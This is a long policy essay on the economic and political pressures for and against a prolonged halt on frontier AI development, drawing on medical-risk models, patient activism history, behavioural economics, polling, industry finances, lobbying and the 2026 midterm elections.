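Almost all of the willingness to risk extinction comes from expected medical advances. A lower death rate can offset that risk directly because both affect whether people stay alive, while extra income can make up for lost lives only through benefits that shrink as people get richer.

A long halt that allowed ordinary growth would gradually weaken the economic case for ending it but leave the medical case almost unchanged. If income kept growing at 2% a year during the halt, it would double in 35 years. With γ at 2, the highest risk worth taking for faster growth alone would then be 2.4% under Jones's formula, half its original level. The highest risk worth taking for the halved death rate alone would still be about 25%.

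None of this shows that AI would halve the death rate, which in the model would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones leaves out safety research that could lower the risk during a delay. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though he acknowledges that many people would be more cautious. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* to allow a pause first. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that some pause is best in certain cases.

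The high value of life also supports spending heavily to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of its scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). A government that spent that much during a halt could tell patients that it was working to end the halt.

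### How much medicine depends on frontier AI

Halving the death rate would require new treatments, and a new drug typically takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to approval. Trials in people take up much of that time. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a 12-week trial, with 71 patients, of a drug it had designed with its own specialised AI to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost some. Insilico had chosen the compound by early 2021, so testing had already taken four years, and larger trials still lay ahead.

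Better AI could also help by choosing drugs that work. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. A system that doubled the success rate would double the number of new medicines, even if trials took as long as they do now. A halt would delay many new medicines if more capable models can do this, but no one has shown that they can.

General-purpose models have started to contribute to medical research. In February 2025 Google described an "AI co-scientist", built on Gemini, which proposed existing drugs that then inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Under a halt that allowed inference, researchers would keep Gemini and narrow tools such as those that predict protein structures, and would lose only what later models could add. Most estimates of that addition are visions of the future, such as Amodei's 2024 essay, which Haggstrom describes as imagining a century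 of scientific progress in a decade.

Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to do little to lower death rates at first, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach people around the world. But in his main model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. If treatments took ten years to follow, about 22% of people with an average of 40 years left would die before receiving them. Fewer than 1% of patients with an average of two years left would live that long.

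Clinical trials change who is harmed by a halt, but they don't reduce the overall harm, since starting a year later still means finishing a year later. If cures would take ten years to arrive, lifting the halt now would do almost nothing for people who are dying now. It would help people who fall ill in ten years' time, most of whom don't yet know they will need a cure.

### AIDS activists and the drug regulator

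Patients have shortened the wait for treatment before. In the mid-1980s, most Americans with AIDS died within a few years of diagnosis, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually required years of trials before a company could sell a drug. In March 1987, activists in New York founded ACT UP, a protest group that demanded faster access to drugs. That month the FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, less than two years after doctors first gave it to patients. Researchers had stopped the main trial early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT.

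In May 1987 the FDA made it easier for seriously ill people to get some experimental drugs outside trials. Activists wanted more, and in October 1988 over a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland, where police arrested more than 170. Later that month the FDA issued rules to speed up the approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases. The activists also learned the science, criticised the design of trials and won seats on official committees.

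In 1989 officials accepted a scheme that let patients who couldn't join a trial take a drug while the trial was still running. Thousands of people received the AIDS drug ddI this way before the FDA approved it in 1991. In December 1992 the agency created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a change in blood tests, on the condition that it later confirms the benefit.

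Drug companies and officials in the Reagan and Bush administrations who disliked regulation also wanted faster approval, which helped the activists. But patients didn't all keep pushing for it. In 1993 a large European trial found that giving AZT before symptoms appeared didn't prolong life. The next year the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of another drug, because patients needed to know whether it worked.

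### The stem-cell funding dispute

The AIDS activists were asking for drugs that already existed, whereas supporters of embryonic stem-cell research campaigned for treatments that nobody had yet made. Scientists first isolated these cells from human embryos in 1998 and hoped to use them to grow replacements for cells lost to diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injury. Opponents objected because obtaining the cells destroyed the embryo.

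In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money to existing cell lines. His administration counted more than 60 such lines, but only about 20 proved usable. Private and state-funded research remained legal.

Patients and their families responded at state level. Robert Klein, a California property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign for Proposition 71, a ballot measure to let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research. The actors Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, and Christopher Reeve, who had been paralysed in a riding accident, prominently supported the research. Californian voters approved the measure in November 2004, with 59% in favour.

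Congress passed bills to loosen the federal limits in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both. Although patients had made the limits unpopular and found a way around them, they stayed in place until a new president, Barack Obama, lifted them in March 2009, seven and a half years after they began. Cures came more slowly than the campaign had suggested. When Californians narrowly approved another $5.5 billion in 2020, the first $3 billion had not yet produced a widely used stem-cell cure.

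### Campaigning for cures that do not yet exist

California's vote is good evidence that people will campaign, and pay, for cures that are still only a hope. But that hope was specific, because scientists could explain how the cells might work and families could connect the research with a disease they knew. Someone who wants to end an AI halt for medical reasons would have to argue that a model that has not been trained would find a treatment they cannot describe. Disease charities have the members and money to campaign, but they would need a more definite promise than that.

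In Bostrom's model, the people closest to death have the strongest reason to want an early launch, but if treatments took years to follow, most of them would not live to benefit. Patients with slow or inherited diseases would be more likely to organise. Parents of sick children have a reason to act and the time to do it, as Klein did. A late halt that also restricted inference would give campaigners a much easier case to make, because patients could point to a tool their doctors used to have.

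The risk would also extend beyond the patients. When the FDA let patients take unproven AIDS drugs, those patients risked mainly their own health. If a government lifted a halt to speed up cures, it would expose everyone to whatever danger had led to the halt, including healthy people who had never agreed to the risk. Some patients would oppose the campaign because it would endanger their own children.

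California could also borrow money to get around the federal limits without persuading Washington to change them. Under a global halt, patients in one state or country would have no legal way to do the same, so they would have to persuade a national government to leave the agreement or renegotiate it.

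## Whether people notice gains they never had

For most voters, a long halt would mean a somewhat lower income than they might have had, rather than a wait for a cure. In the IMF case, where frontier AI would have added half a percentage point to annual growth, an income of 100 at the start of the halt grows to 243 after thirty years, compared with 281 without the halt. Someone who earns 243 would have seen their income more than double, and nothing in their daily life would show them that it could have been 38 higher.

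If a government cut that person's income from 281 to 243, it would probably lose the next election. Psychologists have two explanations for why people might react less to missing out on the same amount. People often don't think about the alternatives they give up, and they may mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Both effects now look weaker or less general than the early experiments suggested.

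### Reminders of what money could buy

In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) asked 150 students to imagine that they could buy a DVD for $14.99. Half chose between buying it and not buying it. For the other half, the option not to buy read "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases". Both groups faced the same choice, but 75% of the first group said they would buy the DVD, compared with 55% of the second. If the students had already been thinking about other uses for the money, the reminder would have made no difference.

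In a test with stereos, a reminder of the price difference changed choices only when it suggested money to spend on something else. When 110 business students chose between a $700 and a $1,000 stereo, 59% took the cheaper one. The share rose to 82% when the cheaper stereo's description added that it would leave them $300. When the more expensive stereo was instead described as costing $300 more, the share was 51%, which is not a meaningful change from 59%.

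Thinking harder didn't help much either, since students who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo responded to the reminder about as much as those who simply chose. The effect also appeared with real money. When 88 students who had just earned $10 chose between two mugs, the reminder raised the cheaper mug's share from 40% to 60%.

Later experiments also found that people neglect opportunity costs, but reminders had much smaller effects. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments with about 12,000 people. On average, a reminder multiplied the odds of choosing the alternative by 1.48, or by 1.34 without the 2009 experiments, which were clear outliers. At the lower figure, the reminder about the DVD would have cut purchases from 75% to about 69%.

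Only a few of these experiments involve public policy. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked Swedish citizens and international health experts to act as policy makers and decide whether to fund a health programme. A reminder that the money could go to other programmes made them six to ten percentage points less likely to fund it. An unpublished study by the same pair found no effect, while a study of criminal sentencing found a large one. Nearly all the experiments asked about imaginary choices.

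A halt also differs from a purchase because someone else has ruled out the alternative. Maguire and colleagues cite work by Weiss and Kivetz, who argue that people under an outside constraint may overestimate what they are missing. Voters might therefore ignore the forgone gains for years, then overestimate them once a politician raised the subject.

### Whether losses weigh more than gains

Economists measure loss aversion with a number, λ. If a gain of $100 adds 100 units of satisfaction, a loss of $100 takes away 100λ. Someone with a λ of 2 would refuse a coin toss that pays $150 or costs $100, because the loss would take away 200 units and the gain would add only 150. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 in a 1992 study of 25 graduate students.

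*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses counted 1.955 times as much as gains on average. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the same data, keeping only lotteries in which the gains and losses were the same size and came in no particular order. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports their estimate as 1.07, which means that losses and gains counted almost equally. The design matters because many experiments offer gains up to twice as large as the losses. Someone who accepts the better half of those bets will look loss-averse.

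A replication project reached a similar result. According to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts in five experiments with 2,001 people and equal-sized gains and losses. Losing a job or part of a pension is a large loss, so these results don't show that voters would treat large losses and gains alike.

The best-known demonstration of loss aversion has another possible explanation. In experiments from around 1990, people who had just received a mug wanted about twice as much to sell it as others would pay to buy one. The marketing professor David Gal suspects that they mostly didn't care about the mugs and stuck with what they had, according to Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened*. Either tendency would help an established halt last. A government that wanted to start a halt would face the same preference for keeping things as they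 are, since AI development would then be the norm.

Whether a forgone gain feels like a loss also depends on what people expected. An investor who bought shares expecting 10% growth would feel a halt as a loss from the first day. A worker who had read for years that AI would soon double incomes might feel the same. Someone born ten years into the halt would have no such expectation. The gap between actual and possible income could therefore widen while fewer people felt it as a loss.

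### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

Even voters who know about the forgone gains may vote against recovering them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how this can happen when every voter is rational and cares only about their expected income. Scaled up to 100 voters, their example works as follows:

- A reform would give 60 people 20 each and cost the other 40 people 20 each. The country gains 400 in total, and most people are better off.
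- Forty of the winners already know who they are, because they work in an industry that will certainly benefit.
- The remaining 60 voters know only that 20 of them will win and 40 will lose. Each expects to lose about 6.7 on average.

All 60 vote no, and the reform fails even though 60 people would have gained from it. Voters can also pass a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, but they then find out who has lost and can repeal it. When they reject a good reform, nobody learns who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds at the next vote.

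After ten years, a halt would be the status quo and lifting it would be the reform. AI researchers, chip makers and their shareholders would know they stood to gain. A translator or an accountant would not know whether more capable AI would raise their pay or replace them, and could not find out while the halt lasted.

This obstacle is weaker if the gains are very large. The uncertain voters expect to lose only if the sure winners gain more than the country as a whole, as in the example, where the sure winners gain 800 and the country gains 400. If lifting the halt added only a few per cent to national income, this could easily happen, because much of the sure winners' gain would come from other people's wages. If it doubled national income, the sure winners would have to gain more than the country's entire previous income. That could happen if machines replaced most workers and the owners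 of the machines kept the proceeds, but governments could tax those owners.

Ciccone (1998), in *Resistance to Reform*, uses the same model to show that uncertainty can also help a reform pass. If a minority would gain a lot and the majority would lose a little, voters may approve the reform because each hopes to be in the minority. Some workers then move into the industries that benefit and vote to keep the reform, including people who would have voted against it had they known their prospects. A country that lifted its halt, even narrowly, might struggle to restore it once firms and careers depended on the new systems.

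The historical evidence comes from trade reform and privatisation. Fernandez and Rodrik point to South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders. *What Drives Opposition to Economic Reforms* used the locations of state-owned companies in India to identify the voters most affected by privatisation, and found strong support for the idea that uncertainty drives opposition. Neither kind of reform carried a risk of extinction, and that risk might lead voters to keep the halt even if they were certain to earn more once it ended.

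### Comparisons with other countries

Voters might notice gains they never had if they see other countries getting them. When one economy shrinks, its voters often punish the government, but they are more forgiving when many economies shrink together. Kayser and Peress (2012), in *Benchmarking across Borders*, split each country's growth into an international part and the part by which the country did better or worse than others. The relative part affected the government's vote up to twice as much as overall national growth did. Few voters look up foreign growth rates, but Kayser and Peress found signs that journalists make the comparison for them in reporting on the economy.

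Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville disputed this in 2021, in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?*, and found little support for the idea. Part of the dispute is about how to read the statistics. If g is growth at home and w is growth abroad, Kayser and Peress's approach amounts to

vote = a + b(g − w) + cw

which is the same equation as

vote = a + bg + (c − b)w

A large b could mean that voters compare countries, or only that they reward growth at home. If they do compare countries, c − b should be negative, because faster growth abroad should hurt a government even if growth at home has not changed. Kayser and Peress have defended their result, and *How does economic openness affect the relative economic voting* lists several later studies that support it, but the question remains open.

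If Kayser and Peress are right that voters compare their country's growth with growth abroad, a global halt would make the lost growth hard to notice. Growth would fall by a similar amount everywhere, so the gap between domestic and world growth (g − w) would barely change, and journalists would have no faster-growing country to use as a comparison. If their critics are right that voters judge only growth at home, a global halt would not protect governments from blame for slower growth.

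Under a partial halt, voters could compare their own economy with those of countries that kept developing frontier AI. A gap as small as the one in the IMF case would still be hard to notice, because economies diverge by that much for many other reasons. Voters would almost certainly notice the eight-point gap implied by Amodei's forecast. They would also see foreign hospitals and companies using AI that they could not buy themselves.

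Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that if the United States paused alone, chips, money and talent would move elsewhere. Even under a treaty, a single country that stayed out could attract the investment and become the new centre of development. Countries would have an economic reason to stay out, and some would have a political one, since standing up to an unpopular America wins votes. The holdout would then be a safety problem and would also show other countries what they could gain by leaving the treaty.

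### How the loss could become visible

Slow growth alone might not build pressure to end a halt, because people would have many other things to blame. Hardship doesn't seem to make people notice opportunity costs either. In five experiments, Plantinga (2015) found that reminders of opportunity costs affected poor people as much as rich ones, which suggests that the poor had not already been thinking about the alternatives.

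An ageing population could turn a forgone gain into an actual loss, because governments would have to raise taxes or cut benefits. OECD countries have about 33 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64, and the OECD expects about 52 by 2050. If a country paid each older person half the average wage, funded by a contribution from everyone aged 20 to 64, the contribution would have to rise from 16.5% of wages to 26%.

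Faster growth would not change that figure if pensions rose in line with wages, but it would lower it a good deal if they rose only with prices. In that case, the contribution would be about 20% after 25 years of wage growth at 1% a year, and about 18% at 1.5% a year. Provided that AI raised wages and not just profits, the extra half point of growth would save workers a little over 2% of their wages, and a politician could describe the loss of that saving as a tax caused by the halt.

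Governments could also raise the retirement age or admit more immigrants, and voters might blame those policies instead of the halt. Older voters may react differently to arguments about opportunity cost. In one consumer experiment, Persson and Tinghög found that older people became more willing to spend after being reminded of opportunity costs, the reverse of the usual result.

Official estimates could put a number on the loss from an AI halt. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has assumed since 2020 that leaving the European Union will make the country about 4% less productive in the long run than staying would have. Nobody can observe the missing output, but politicians and newspapers often quote the figure. By 2025 most Britons told pollsters that leaving had been a mistake, though they had many reasons besides the 4%. The government still ruled out rejoining. An estimate for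 an AI halt would be easier to dismiss, because the growth forecasts behind it differ widely.

People would notice immediately if a halt took away tools they already used. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from Italy's privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users complained that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

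A crisis might matter more than any of these. Fernandez and Rodrik note that major trade liberalisations have almost always followed a change of regime or an economic crisis. Price shocks also ended some earlier bans on technologies. In a deep recession, voters could want to end the halt without a clear idea of what it had cost them, because the government needed something to try.

### What people say about slowing AI now

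Recent polls show wide support for restraint in the United States and Britain. They differ a good deal in what they asked:

- Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.
- YouGov asked 2,344 British adults in January 2025 about outlawing AI models smarter than humans, and 60% were in favour. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, paid for the poll.
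- The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause on large AI models in 2023, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

The institute's 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. Gallup's question mentions slower development, but none of these questions mentions a halt lasting decades or what a halt might cost the respondent. If stating that cost moved opinion as much as Persson and Tinghög's reminder did, support in the British poll would fall from 60% to between 50% and 54%, while Gallup's large majority would remain.

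People also support restraint for different reasons, and some of those reasons could disappear. Leicht describes American support for a pause as an alliance of people worried about jobs, the environment, the power of technology companies and human extinction. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. Republican Senator Josh Hawley sympathised with their concerns, while moderate Democrats dismissed the idea within hours. Leicht expects the alliance to break up over the details of a law. A long halt could also weaken the alliance, because someone who supported the halt to protect jobs might change sides once an ageing country ran short of workers.

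Polls taken now also leave out many of the people who would decide whether to end a long halt. If a halt were still in force in 2055, every voter under 48 would have been too young for these surveys. Finke notes that data on public support are sparse in most countries, and a global halt would depend on many of those countries.

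## Firms, investors and regions with a stake in frontier AI

AI chipmakers would notice their losses from a halt on the first day, while voters might hardly notice theirs. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few large losers can sway a government more than millions of small ones, even when the small losses total far more.

When a government changes a policy, everyone affected gets the benefit, including people who did nothing to bring the change about. Each of them therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. Someone will pay for a campaign alone only if

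s × V × p > C

where V is the value of the change to the whole group, s is that person's share of it, p is how much the campaign raises the chance of success, and C is what the campaign costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that lifting a halt is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million households and $10 billion to one company, and that a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of lifting it by one percentage point. The company's expected gain from the campaign is $100 million, so it pays for it. Each household's expected gain is $10. The households could fund the same campaign by giving 50 cents each, but each does better by keeping its 50 cents and hoping that the others pay. Their combined expected gain would be $1 billion, ten times the company's.

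The company in this example is a concentrated interest, meaning it belongs to a small group whose members each have a large stake. Olson thought large groups lobby mainly as a by-product of other activities. A union or a pensioners' association, for example, attracts members with services such as insurance, then spends some of their fees on politics. His theory doesn't explain movements that people join out of conviction, such as environmentalism, very well. It also applies less to voting, which takes so little effort that a large group can win at the ballot box without raising much money.

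### Who would lose, and how much

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, probably has the largest stake of any single company. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* gives estimates of $410 billion in revenue and $239 billion in profit for the financial year ending in January 2027. Four years earlier the figures were about $27 billion and $4.4 billion. Under a halt that allowed inference, Nvidia could still sell chips for running existing models. It is unclear how much Nvidia would lose, because outsiders can't see how much computing the AI companies buy. The asset manager Invesco cites this lack of information as one reason investors struggle to judge whether the boom is too large.

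OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so they have less other revenue to rely on than the larger technology companies. Anthropic plans nearly $520 billion of infrastructure commitments, by Invesco's count, and could hardly meet them without much higher revenue. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could live on search, software, shopping and advertising. But NDTV reports that these four are expected to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, and that they have almost $2.4 trillion of other commitments, such as leases and energy, most of it related to AI.

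These companies used to fund AI from the profits of their older businesses. That money is running short, so they increasingly borrow. Lenders, unlike shareholders, receive the same interest payments however good the next model is, so they mainly need existing models to earn enough to cover the debt. If a halt threatened that, they might be as satisfied with a government rescue as with an end to the halt.

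Ordinary savers have a stake through pension and index funds, which commonly hold shares in every large company. Seven technology companies account for over a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, according to *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, a Wall Street Journal column by Greg Ip reprinted in Hindustan Times. If those seven lost half their value and nothing else moved, a fund tracking the index would fall by at least a sixth. Savers are too numerous to organise easily, but pensioners' associations and unions already exist and could lobby as a by-product of their other work, as Olson described. Their members would see the loss on their statements.

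Ip notes that 33 American counties have 72% of the country's data centres, so a slump in building them would affect few places. It could be serious for those counties, because data centres pay a good deal of local tax. But they employ few people once construction ends, so they inspire little local loyalty.

The economies most exposed to a halt are outside the United States. When Ip wrote in the spring of 2026, Taiwan's trade surplus had reached 24% of its GDP, largely because of AI. South Korea's main share index, which includes the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, had risen 78% since January. If companies stopped building data centres for larger training runs, Taiwan would lose more than the United States relative to its size. Taiwan also avoids Olson's problem of getting people to contribute, because its government can already tax its citizens and speak for them.

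### AI's share of American growth

American politicians often hear that AI is holding up the economy. Gizmodo reported that Donald Trump used this argument against state regulation in November 2025, when he wrote that AI investment was making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world. Estimates of how much AI contributes to the economy vary widely, mostly because they treat imports differently.

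GDP counts what a country produces. ColoradoBiz quotes Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, on a sofa that a shop buys from China for $500 and sells for $1,000. American GDP mostly records the $500 difference. In the same way, statisticians count a data centre's chips as investment and then subtract the imported ones. The two entries cancel, so a chip made in Taiwan neither adds to American GDP nor reduces it.

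Ip reports that Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, calculated that computer spending added 1.7 percentage points to growth of about 2% a year in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports. Federal Reserve economists used a broader measure that included software, data centres and power infrastructure, and arrived at 0.73 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The table compares these with other estimates.

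| Who | Period | AI's contribution to US growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | No |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Close to zero | Yes |
| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | 1.7 points | No |
| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | 0.4 points | Yes |
| Federal Reserve economists | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points | Yes |

By the third quarter, imports of computers and chips roughly offset the contribution of investment in computers and software, according to the revised data in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

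By Tedeschi's figures, American producers got roughly 0.4 points of growth from the rise in computer spending. The other 1.3 points, about three quarters of the total, went to producers in other countries. If a halt stopped the spending from rising, most of the direct damage would occur in the countries that make the chips.

The AI boom has also taken resources from other industries, and a halt would return some of them. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that other business investment fell year on year for six consecutive quarters through the first quarter of 2026. Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) describes builders outside the AI industry who can't find workers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this a form of Dutch disease, in which one booming sector draws capital and labour away from the rest.

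Asianet Newsable reports Slok's warning that AI investment could shrink as fast as it is growing. He estimates that it is growing by about 0.85% of GDP each year, compared with about 0.5% at the peak of the housing boom. Some of this spending goes to imports, so US GDP would fall by less than investment, but displaced builders and engineers would not find other work immediately.

Falling share prices could do more harm than the lost construction. Baker attributes the strong consumer spending of late 2026 to stock market gains. According to Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), a fall in the S&P 500 of about 7% between June and December would leave household wealth flat for the year and cut GDP growth by around two thirds of a point, which is more than Tedeschi's entire net figure for computers. Ip expects the average worker to escape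 the worst of it, since most people live on wages rather than shares. If so, a halt would first hurt wealthy people, who can get politicians' attention more easily than most.

### How markets took the calls to slow down

Investors had a small test in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote on the 12th that AI companies needed more time to strengthen oversight and safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, quickly expressed support.

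Chip shares were already weak. NDTV reported that the calls helped end a tentative recovery and left the main index of American chip makers 19% below its June peak. The index had doubled earlier in the year, so it was still up about 60% since January. Interest rates were also rising and cheaper Chinese models were gaining ground, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Amodei.

Invesco told its clients to expect a short-lived scare. It thought demand for computing depends on both better models and wider adoption, and that a slowdown threatens only the first. In its view, existing models would get cheaper, more firms would use them, and data centres would stay busy. It also doubted that the companies were serious about slowing down, since Anthropic had not changed its investment plans. Invesco makes money when its clients stay invested, but its reasoning fits the modest fall in prices.

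A binding halt would be a much bigger shock than a blog post. A standard formula values a share at

price = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the return they require and g is the yearly growth they expect in the payout. If D is $4, r is 10% and g is 6%, the share is worth $100. If a halt cuts g to 3%, the share is worth $57, a fall of 43%, even though the company has not yet lost a single customer. The people who held shares on the day the halt was announced would bear that loss.

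Invesco suspected that software firms whose products AI might replace would benefit from a slowdown. Those firms would also be a concentrated interest, with a reason to defend the halt.

### Lobbying and the midterm elections

AI companies have quickly increased their lobbying spending from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the government watchdog group POGO. The companies' own headline figures add up to only $5.79 million because Nvidia reported under a different accounting rule, as Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs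 talk antitrust* (2026).

These sums are tiny compared with the profits at stake. Nvidia's reported $2.15 million in lobbying for the quarter equals about five minutes of its expected profit for the year. Olson's inequality implies that a company facing a halt would spend far more than it now does on lobbying over export controls and safety tests.

The industry has already spent much more on elections, through committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two networks led the way in the midterms of November 2026:

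- Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Candidates it backed won 41 of 48 races, with two others still undecided.
- Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Amodei is among its donors. Ten of its 17 candidates won.

The better record of Leading the Future means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, so it could still advertise an overall success rate of about 92%.

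Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), written for the news site The Intercept, tracked the AI committees' spending and found them changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. According to his figures, reported in Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only about $8.5 million in the run-up to the general election, and about 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, about three quarters said that support from an AI committee would make them less likely to back a candidate.

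Leading the Future had one notable victory in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But his defeat mobilised people worried about AI safety, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican senator, Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then, as governor-elect, supported state regulation of AI.

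The election was only partly about AI. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and voters were also unhappy about the war with Iran and the cost of living. Still, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The industry's greatest advantage today is that blocking a law is easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A halt would reverse this advantage, because once Congress had written the restrictions into law, the industry would need 60 votes to repeal them. A president might be able to act sooner by leaving the underlying agreement, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The industry would then need to persuade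 only the president, and Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections.

### Opponents near the data centres and inside the companies

In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Twenty of the votes were in Ohio, where two small cities banned data centres with more than 75% in favour. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on the facilities that use the most water, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Many of the measures were milder. Some apply only to facilities with more than 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or expire after 180 days.

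Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Olson's theory seems to predict that the industry would have won, but the residents were a concentrated interest too, because a few thousand people near a proposed site would live with the noise and feared higher electricity bills. A referendum also let them act with little effort, and the companies could still build in another county. A national halt would remove that option, and would require people far from any data centre to care about a danger they can't see or hear.

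Local limits on data centres could slow frontier AI without a ban. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argues in Mint that investors who expect computing to become scarce will reserve more of it for paying customers and less for developing new models. He supports a construction slowdown for that reason, but he doesn't want to stop AI. Many people who vote against data centres don't want to stop it either. Residents who object to the noise from a data centre would have little reason to defend a ban on training if the company built it somewhere that didn't disturb them.

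Limits also help incumbents. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to command higher rents because they will face less new competition. A halt could likewise reduce competition for existing models. Under the MIRI draft, no newcomer could legally repeat the full-scale training runs behind the leading models of 2026, so the owners of those models might come to see advantages in the halt.

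Self-interest could also explain some of AI executives' support for a slower pace. Rajan thinks each lab races because it fears that a rival will get ahead or handle the power badly. If all of them slowed together, each could spend less without losing its place. However, an agreement to slow down could break competition law, and Infobae reports that OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

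The executives may still be sincere. Amodei asked for more time and outside scrutiny, and some of the employees who support restraint stand to gain a lot of money from their companies' growth. But Amodei called for a slower pace, not a halt lasting decades, and an executive who supports a few months' delay may fight a ban that would end the company's main line of work. Public opposition from the White House and Beijing has made even the delay uncertain.

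### How the stakes would change over decades

The industry would be at its strongest before a halt began, when companies had the most money and the most to lose. Any government that managed to start a halt would already have defeated them, divided them or [paid some of them off].

The halt would still be at risk over the next few years. Cloud companies generally depreciate servers over five or six years, so at the first election after the halt they would still own fairly new equipment bought for training. Their researchers would know how to build the next model, and their shareholders would remember the old share price. If a new president reversed the halt then, the companies, researchers and shareholders could recover much of what they had lost.

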